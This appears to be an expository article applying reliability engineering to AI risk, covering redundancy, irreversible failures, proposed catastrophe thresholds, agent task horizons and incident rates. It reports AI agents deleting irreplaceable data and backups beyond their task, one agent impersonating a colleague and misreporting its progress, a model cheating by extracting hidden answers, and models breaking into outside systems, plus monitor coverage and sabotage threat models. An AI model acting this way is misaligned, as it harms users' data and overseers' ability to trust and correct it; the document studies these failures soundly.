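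A person and an AI may have less similar weaknesses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging laboratory safety by the hazards that both miss. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6%. If the AI overlooks everything the researcher overlooks, they miss 20%, and the assistant adds nothing. The benefit therefore depends on how much their misses overlap, which has to be measured, and on the researcher not becoming less careful with the AI there.

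### Arguing for independence

Engineers sometimes have good reasons to assume that failures are independent even when they can't measure independence. Butler and Finelli consider the assumption reasonable, though not provable or testable, for physical faults in computers that have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They reject it for design mistakes, because those come from human reasoning, and isolating two computers doesn't stop their designers from making the same mistake.

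Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their argument on the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather, which impairs cameras, but metal objects can cause radar errors that cameras don't make. In fog, a camera may miss a real object, while lidar may detect a false one in reflections from the air. Their method counts these two errors separately, so the errors don't add up to a majority for the same mistake. They also expect the car to slow down in heavy fog, which makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous.

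This is a much better argument than pointing to two separately trained networks that use the same camera. But different sensors don't protect against a fault in something that both channels use, such as a map, a power supply or the software that combines their outputs. Engineers look for these shared dependencies in a *common-mode analysis*. They list what the channels share, including location, maintenance and specification, and then either remove each dependency or explain why it can't disable both. Aviation's rule on single failures likewise requires manufacturers to justify independence before they rely on it.

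Such an analysis can support a moderate claim. If it gives good reason to believe that at most 1% of failures are shared, and if independent failures are brief, two channels tested to 10⁻⁴ per hour support a joint rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour. To claim 10⁻⁹ from the same tests, engineers would have to show that at most one failure in 100,000 has a shared cause. A single overlooked connection could make that false, and 30,000 hours of testing would probably not reveal the connection.

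## Recoverable and irreversible failures

Redundancy can make failures rarer, but a failure rate doesn't measure what happens after a failure. If engineers can repair the damage, the main losses are time and money. An *absorbing failure* is one they can't repair, so the system never leaves the failed state.

### Repair and availability

Unlike mean time to failure (MTTF), mean time between failures (MTBF) exists only for a system that returns to service after a repair. The *availability* of such a system is the share of time in which it works over the long run:

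availability = MTTF / (MTTF + mean repair time)

Suppose systems A and B both have a constant failure rate of one per 1,000 hours. Engineers can repair A in an hour, so its availability is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. It fails about nine times a year and is out of service for about nine hours. Nobody can repair B. Its chance of lasting a year is exp(−8.76), or about one in 6,400. On average, B works for 11% of its first year and 1% of its first decade, and its long-run availability is zero.

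Availability doesn't measure the harm each failure does. A website that stops for 3.6 seconds every hour has an availability of 99.9%, and few visitors would notice. An aircraft whose controls stopped that often would have the same availability but would be too dangerous to fly.

The same failure can be irreversible for one part of a system but recoverable for the system as a whole. A dead disk never works again, but its data survive if another disk holds a copy. A crash destroys one aircraft and kills the people on board, while the rest of the fleet keeps flying.

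### Why averages fail for a single process

Averages over time suit system A because it works for far more hours than it is down. An insurer can rely on averages over a fleet because the premiums on thousands of surviving units pay for a few losses. Neither average describes the prospects of a single process that one loss would end.

Suppose a business has a 99% chance each year of growing by 10% and a 1% chance of going bankrupt for good. The average value of a very large number of such businesses, counting bankrupt ones as zero, grows by 8.9% a year, because 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. After a century, the average is about 5,000 times the starting value. An investor with a small share in thousands of them would do very well, but someone who owned only one would have a 63% chance of ending the century with nothing.

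Humanity is like the owner of a single business. If a catastrophe ended humanity, no later period could make up for the loss, and nobody could try again or study the failure and correct its cause. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that other dangerous industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, but irreversible or global harm from AI would remove that feedback.

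Humanity's survival so far is some evidence about the risk of extinction, but only from dangers that have existed for a long time. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies reasoning similar to the rule for failure-free testing to the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, its chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%.

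One objection is that people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, so they would count zero extinctions whatever the rate had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that this bias is unlikely to change their limits much. But they offer no such limit for dangers that earlier humans didn't face, such as nuclear war and advanced AI.

### Small yearly risks over a long time

If the probability of catastrophe is p every year, the cumulative risk over n years is

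1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction gives a 9.5% chance over a century (1 − 0.999^100). The *Stern Review* (2006), the British government's report on the economics of climate change, discounted future benefits at this yearly rate to allow for the chance that nobody would be alive to enjoy them. A discount factor in reinforcement learning similarly acts as a chance of termination.

| Yearly probability | Risk within 100 years | Risk within 1,000 years |
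|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| One in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years at about one in six. At a constant rate, that is about 0.18% a year, and the mean time to catastrophe would be about 550 years. Ord doesn't expect the rate to stay constant. He thinks it could fall very low if humanity survives the present period and learns to manage the dangers it has created.

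A falling rate can leave a positive chance of never failing. Suppose the yearly rate is 0.1% for the first century and halves every century after that. The total rate accumulated over all time is

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then exp(−0.2), or 82%. The mean time to catastrophe is infinite, even though the chance of a catastrophe is 18%.

The rate has to fall quickly enough, however. If it is 0.1% a year in the first century, half that in the second, a third of that initial rate in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly rates grows without limit. The chance of survival is still 47% after 1,000 centuries and 24% after a million, but it approaches zero over time.

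The value of preventing a catastrophe this century depends on the risk in later centuries, as Ord shows with a simple model. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity survives five more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one. If the risk is one in six now but one in 10,000 in every later century, removing this century's risk raises the average from about 8,300 centuries to 10,000.

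David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) uses this kind of model to challenge a common argument for prioritizing existential risk. Proponents of the argument often say that the current risk is high. But if the risk stays high, a later century will probably bring the catastrophe anyway, so protecting this century achieves little in the long run. They therefore need a reason to expect a large and lasting fall in risk. Preventing a catastrophe now would still save the people alive today.

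### Proposed limits on catastrophic AI risk

US nuclear regulators already require reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). A reactor at that limit would have a 0.4% chance of core damage in forty years, and 400 such reactors would average one case every 25 years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two limits that British regulators use for a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a common rule in safety regulation is to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

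*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses the core-damage limit as a model for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wasil and colleagues give examples of limits for AI. Developers would have to show that the risk is below one in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and for major threats from AI-enabled biological weapons, and below one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

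These limits are only illustrations, and they don't specify a time period. A risk of one in 100,000 per year adds up to 0.1% over a century. If the limit applied to each new model and developers released 50 models a year, the total could reach 4.9% over the same period.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposes a much stricter limit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to one in 100 million per year. He wants the risk from AI to be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. His figure matches Ord's estimate of one in a million per century for asteroids and comets.

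Russell also derives a limit from nuclear power in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year and reasons that the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times lower. The US limit for core damage is 1,000 times higher than his starting point, so the same reasoning from that limit would allow an extinction risk of between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

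Core damage is much less severe than extinction. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The closest equivalent in AI might be a model that escapes its developer's control but that people can still shut down.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The main objection to these limits is that nobody can tell whether an AI developer meets them. Koessler and colleagues explain that past incidents provide little data, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Russell himself testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk of extinction.

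Reactor engineers have better evidence than AI developers do, because they can combine the measured failure rates of pumps and valves and compare the result with a record that includes several core-damage accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to advanced AI but recognises that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

Breaking a scenario into stages can make its probability easier to judge, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about the stages from the first idea to the release of a weapon. If there are five stages and each estimate is half the true value, the combined probability is too low by a factor of 32. Companies would also have an incentive to choose low estimates, since a high one could stop them from releasing a model.

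The case for a limit is that developers accept some level of risk whether or not they state it. A limit set in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk remains is acceptable. It also lets regulators compare different dangers on the same scale.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which developers first choose an acceptable risk, then model how much ability an AI system could have before exceeding it. In practice, developers would rely mainly on the resulting *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, because they can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. This is sensible as long as nobody assumes that testing has confirmed the original risk figure.

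Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn companies' capability thresholds into common limits on expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They could apply this to cyberattacks, although their values for the number of attacks and the success rates are only illustrative. They found too little evidence to support any estimates for biological weapons.

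Expected harm also doesn't distinguish irreversible losses from recoverable ones. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, the same as 8,000 certain deaths in separate accidents. Humanity could recover from the accidents and learn from them. A safety standard that limits expected harm therefore also needs a separate, stricter limit on irreversible losses.

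### Numbers in laws and company policies

By late 2026, the main US state laws and company policies set a minimum size for a catastrophe but apparently no limit on its probability. Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same figures. OpenAI states that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm, and that it doesn't release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Its description of how it decides whether the risk is acceptable gives no maximum probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't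 give a number either.

Those policies resemble earlier ones. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in 2025, and none expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. None set a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The European Union's code of practice requires developers who sign it to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but the developers choose the thresholds themselves.

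Developers use other numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Magic, whose threshold is a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks, and Meta, which considers software flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. These figures measure what a model can do, and calculating the chance of a catastrophe from them requires further assumptions. Vaguer terms are also common. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that "meaningful uplift", a phrase used for help with biological weapons, is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

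A draft federal bill that Anthropic has promoted would also set a severity threshold for blocking a model. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the government could block a model only if it put at least 50 people at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or risked at least $1 billion in property damage.

A threshold of 50 deaths puts a disaster from which a country would recover within years in the same category as human extinction. Aviation's category of catastrophic failures is just as broad, since it starts at two deaths, but no single crash could end aviation.

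### Irreversible actions by AI agents

AI agents already take irreversible actions, on a much smaller scale. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. They searched the runs for possibly unsafe actions and had an AI judge examine each one in the context of the whole run.

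The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Most of the actions destroyed files, data or databases. In one task that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run.

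If the 49 or so irreversible actions all happened in different runs, about 1.9% of runs contained one. At that rate, an agent would have an 86% chance of taking at least one such action in 100 runs. These figures are rough because Rahman and colleagues' two AI judges disagreed most on this part of the study. The runs were also benchmark tasks, which testers can usually restart from a fresh copy, so the audit doesn't measure how often agents cause lasting damage in ordinary use.

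In the same study, recovery depended heavily on the feedback agents got from their surroundings. After a first mistake, software agents failed to notice it in their own reasoning 76% of the time, but still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating computers usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they got less feedback on how to fix them.

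*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) proposes choosing safeguards by whether people can recover from a failure. It puts healthcare and critical infrastructure in the highest of four risk tiers, for irreversible harm, and software deployment one tier lower, for serious but recoverable harm. Classifying risk by field is imprecise, because a software agent that deletes the only copy of a company's database also causes irreversible harm.

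### Backups, undo and staged permissions

A backup turns an irreversible failure into a recoverable one. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database once per 1,000 hours. If engineers copy the database every hour and can restore it in an hour, each deletion loses about half an hour of data on average and causes an hour of downtime.

The backup may itself have a latent failure. The table is based on an assumed rate of one such failure per 10,000 hours and uses the same approximation as for latent failures in aircraft parts.

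| Protection | Mean time to permanent loss |
|---|---|
| No backup | 42 days |
| Backup tested every month | 3 years |
| Backup tested every day | 95 years |
| Backup tested every day, but the agent also deletes it in 5% of cases | 2 years |

The last row is a common-cause failure. An agent that is clearing disk space may well delete the backup too, and more frequent testing would hardly help. The backup has to be stored where the agent has no permission to change it.

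An undo period instead delays the point at which an action becomes permanent. Suppose a system keeps deleted files for 30 days. If people take five days on average to notice a wrong deletion, and the chance of noticing is the same every day, they will miss the deadline in 0.25% of cases. If they take 30 days on average, they will miss it in 37%. The agent may not warn them, since 84% of the failed software and computer runs in the study by Rahman and colleagues ended with a step that looked correct.

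With staged permissions, an agent can read files freely, change only what the system can restore, and take permanent actions only with a person's approval. This requires the system to recognise which actions are permanent. In the audit, a simple search for dangerous text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions. If such a search were used to trigger approval requests, even a perfect reviewer would lengthen the mean time between unsafe actions by only 30%.

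Requiring approval for everything except actions known to be reversible is therefore safer. But it produces more requests, and Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the weaknesses of human oversight. A reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous requests makes the resulting accidents 20 times rarer. If fatigue from the extra requests lowers the catch rate to 50%, the reviewer only halves the number of accidents.

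None of these methods can reverse every kind of harm. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a leaked password secret again or bring back a patient who died after receiving the wrong drug. Requiring approval before an action can still prevent such harm. Once someone has stolen a copy of an AI model, its developer can't delete that copy by shutting down the original.

Recovery also fails if the AI system can interfere with the means of recovery. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes being unable to reliably shut a model down. An off switch that can't reliably shut the model down is no longer an independent safeguard, and neither is a backup that the model can delete.

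An action can be irreversible even if it does no immediate harm. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems could commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by manipulating how developers train the next generation of models. It expects that such sabotage would generally be irreversible only if it went unnoticed. If such sabotage raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.1%, the risk over the following century would rise from 1% to 9.5%.

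## Failure rates of long-running AI agents

An AI agent that works for days without supervision has many chances to do lasting harm, so people who rely on it want to know its failure rate per hour. The closest measure is the *task horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, not how long the agent can run safely.

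### The task horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. It pays professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a *log-logistic curve* to the results:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

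S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading h as the length of time an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel.

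In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) noted that month that it had about 230 tasks in all and none over 30 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

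Horizons in everyday work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with internal records from OpenAI and Google. The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was 33 times shorter in OpenAI's records and 41 times shorter in Google's. Part of this gap could come from assignments that no agent could finish. If more than a fifth of a company's assignments were impossible, no agent could reach 80% overall, however short the assignments were.

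### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model explains METR's original data well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The rationale is that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. Success then falls exponentially:

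S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Its failure rate would be 0.35 per hour of human work. If it worked five times as fast as a person, the rate would be 1.7 per hour of elapsed time.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a *Weibull curve*:

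S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower failure rate at every task length, but k hardly changed. With a k of 0.6, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

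OpenAI's internal records show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the October results. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%.

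### How mixed tasks imitate a falling rate

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that such curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because they compare different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 1 per hour. An agent then succeeds on 64% of one-hour tasks, 31% of five-hour tasks and 18% of ten-hour tasks. The failure rate calculated from these success rates starts at 0.55 per hour and drops to about 0.1 as tasks get longer, even though the rate is constant within each task. It drops because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Demographers see the same effect in death records, because the frailest people die first.

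METR's tasks are mixed in this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. An analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, which Zhao cites, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data had the same outcome every time. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have.

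Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. A mixture of tasks with rising rates can produce the same curve. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because their curves would be identical.

### What repeated runs can show

Running the same task twice gives the missing information. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−2λt), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a task with the same failure rate and twice the length. In the example, two runs both succeed on 18% of five-hour tasks, which equals the single-run success rate on ten-hour tasks. This equality holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

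If the rate follows a Weibull curve within each task, the general rule is

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The equivalent single task is four times as long for a falling failure rate with k = 0.5, and 1.4 times as long for a rising one with k = 2, so the distance between the two curves gives k.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate in any of the main analyses, although Zhao notes that this doesn't prove the rate never falls. Many of the best models showed evidence of a rising rate. The table gives the number of models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes whose 95% interval for k lay entirely above 1.

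| Runs included | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row matters because runs started together may share a fault, such as a server problem. Their outcomes would then agree more often than those of independent runs, which would look like a rising rate. The last row shows that the result for the second release depends on how METR obtained the human times.

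The analysis also relies on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed.
- Long tasks have the same mixture of difficulties as short ones.
- The success curve is log-logistic.
- A long task is like a short one that continues for longer.

METR's data can't test the last assumption, because each task has only one length. Without that assumption, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Zhao suggests running agents on nested versions of the same task, each longer than the last, and planting errors in some of them to see whether mistakes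 cause more mistakes.

Whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works determines whether splitting up a long job helps. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a job, and a developer divides the job into four equal parts and gives each to a fresh agent. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of finishing the whole job stays at 50%. If the rate rises over time, with a Weibull shape parameter of k = 1.5, the chance increases to 71%, because no agent works long enough to reach the higher failure rates. If the rate falls over time, with k = 0.6, the chance drops to 30%, because each fresh agent starts when its failure rate is highest.

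### From 50% to 99.9%

Few people would trust an agent with important work if it failed half the time. To find the horizon at a higher success rate, researchers have to extend the fitted curve, and the result depends heavily on which curve they choose. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Required success rate | Constant rate | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
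|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 7.1 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 26 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, its 99.9% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 99.9% of the time, is about h/690 at a constant failure rate, h/5,600 on the log-logistic curve and h/54,000 on the Weibull curve. The highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of about two at 80% and almost 80 at 99.9%. Ord reports that, when fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the log-logistic curve does. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but he considers the Weibull curve more plausible before looking at the data and concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

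METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the estimate. By the rule for failure-free testing, an agent would have to solve about 3,000 different tasks of the same length without a failure to show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. If one task in 500 were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, a perfect agent would score only 99.8%.

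A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day can run that job a few thousand times and measure the success rate directly, instead of estimating it from a curve. The result applies only to jobs like those it tested.

### Errors and recovery during a run

Experiments that record each step can show how agents fail during long runs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models 10,664 times in total on four kinds of artificial task. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, each of which revealed only the next, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. The table gives the success rates of four of the models.

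| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

These models are far behind the best current ones, so their success rates are out of date, but how those rates decline as steps increase is still interesting. At a constant failure rate per step, Qwen's 87% success rate at eight steps would become 76% at 16. It fell to 13%, and that gap is too large to be chance even if each figure comes from only about 15 runs. Across the whole study, however, a constant failure rate fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

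Mittal also found that accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and treated this as evidence of a rising failure rate. But accuracy would fall even at a constant rate of new mistakes if agents rarely recovered, because each mistake would spoil the steps after it. To test whether the failure rate rises, researchers would have to look only at runs that are still free of mistakes at each step, and measure how often the agent makes its first mistake there.

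Mittal's paper projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but a single agent with that reliability would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). A mixture of very reliable and very unreliable agents could have the same average reliability and average 42% success.

Long runs also fill a model's context, the text it can use at each step, so Mittal tested whether this caused the decline. When agents were given a shortened history, success fell faster as the number of steps grew, possibly because the cuts removed notes they needed. Putting all the operations in one message barely changed the rate of decline. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text.

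Mistakes often go unnoticed for most of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the source of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

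In another run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. Rahman and colleagues, for example, found that software agents still solved 72% of tasks after a first mistake. The value of recovery is easy to calculate. If an agent makes an error with probability e per step and corrects a fraction c of its errors before they do harm,

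failure rate per step = e × (1 − c)

With a 1% chance of error per step, an agent that never corrects its errors has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps. Correcting 90% of its errors raises that chance to 37%, and correcting 99% raises it to 90%. Better correction can therefore make up for a model that still errs often.

Going back to an earlier state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

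### Finished tasks and unsafe actions

A task horizon reflects only task failures, not harmful actions. An agent that deletes someone's data to free disk space may still complete its task, and one that stops to ask for help may fail without harming anyone. The rate of harm can rise as the rate of task failure falls, because a more persistent agent may complete more tasks and also get around more safeguards.

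Rabanser and colleagues argue that average success rates leave out much of what people need to know about reliability. Standard benchmarks don't measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail or limits the harm when it does. To measure consistency, they run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has an average score of 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both succeed 50% of the time, but only the first lets a user learn which tasks are safe to delegate.

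A study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose faster. The study keeps safety out of its overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. Its safety measure combines the share of tasks with a violation and the severity of the violations, so it doesn't give a rate per hour. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks.

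The task horizon that METR (2026) measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator could count such a run as a success, a failure or an unsafe action, and each choice would give a different rate.

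### Incident counts without exposure

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Nobody can turn these counts into failure rates without knowing how many hours the agents ran. If OpenAI's 19 cases occurred over ten million agent-hours, the rate would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but it would be 1,000 times lower if they occurred over ten billion.

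In Anthropic's cases, the models were supposed to be in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They could break into outside systems only in tests with such a connection, so the relevant exposure is those tests rather than all use of Anthropic's models.

A usable failure rate needs four things:

- **An event definition.** Reviewers must be able to decide whether a case counts, for example "permanent deletion of data that the task didn't require deleting".
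- **A unit of exposure.** This could be an hour of running time, a task or an action that could do harm. Hours suit agents that do similar work all day, but an agent that mostly reads files builds up many hours with little risk.
- **Detection coverage.** This is the share of real events that the developer finds.
- **A fixed version.** The model, tools, permissions and surrounding software must stay the same, since an update can make earlier evidence invalid.

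The software around a model can also cause an agent to fail, and a failure rate for the model alone would leave out such failures. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the controlling agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

With these details, the calculation is simple:

failure rate = events found / (detection coverage × exposure)

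If a developer's monitor catches 60% of unsafe events and finds three in ten million agent-hours, the estimated rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Developers can estimate the percentage caught by planting known unsafe runs in the records and counting how many the monitor flags. Planted runs may be easier to find than real ones, in which case the true rate is higher than the estimate.

Coverage is especially hard to establish for long runs, because a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something harmful. A monitor that examines one action at a time could have much poorer coverage of long tasks, even if its coverage of short ones is excellent. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents and added monitoring of whole runs. It also argues that tests should match the length and variety of runs in real use.

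### A million agents at once

Suppose a million agents run continuously, and each causes a serious failure at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. One agent would run for 1,140 years on average before a serious failure. The whole fleet would have

1,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ × 24 = 2.4 serious failures a day

That is 876 failures a year. To keep the average to one a year, each agent would need a failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, roughly a ninth of aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition.

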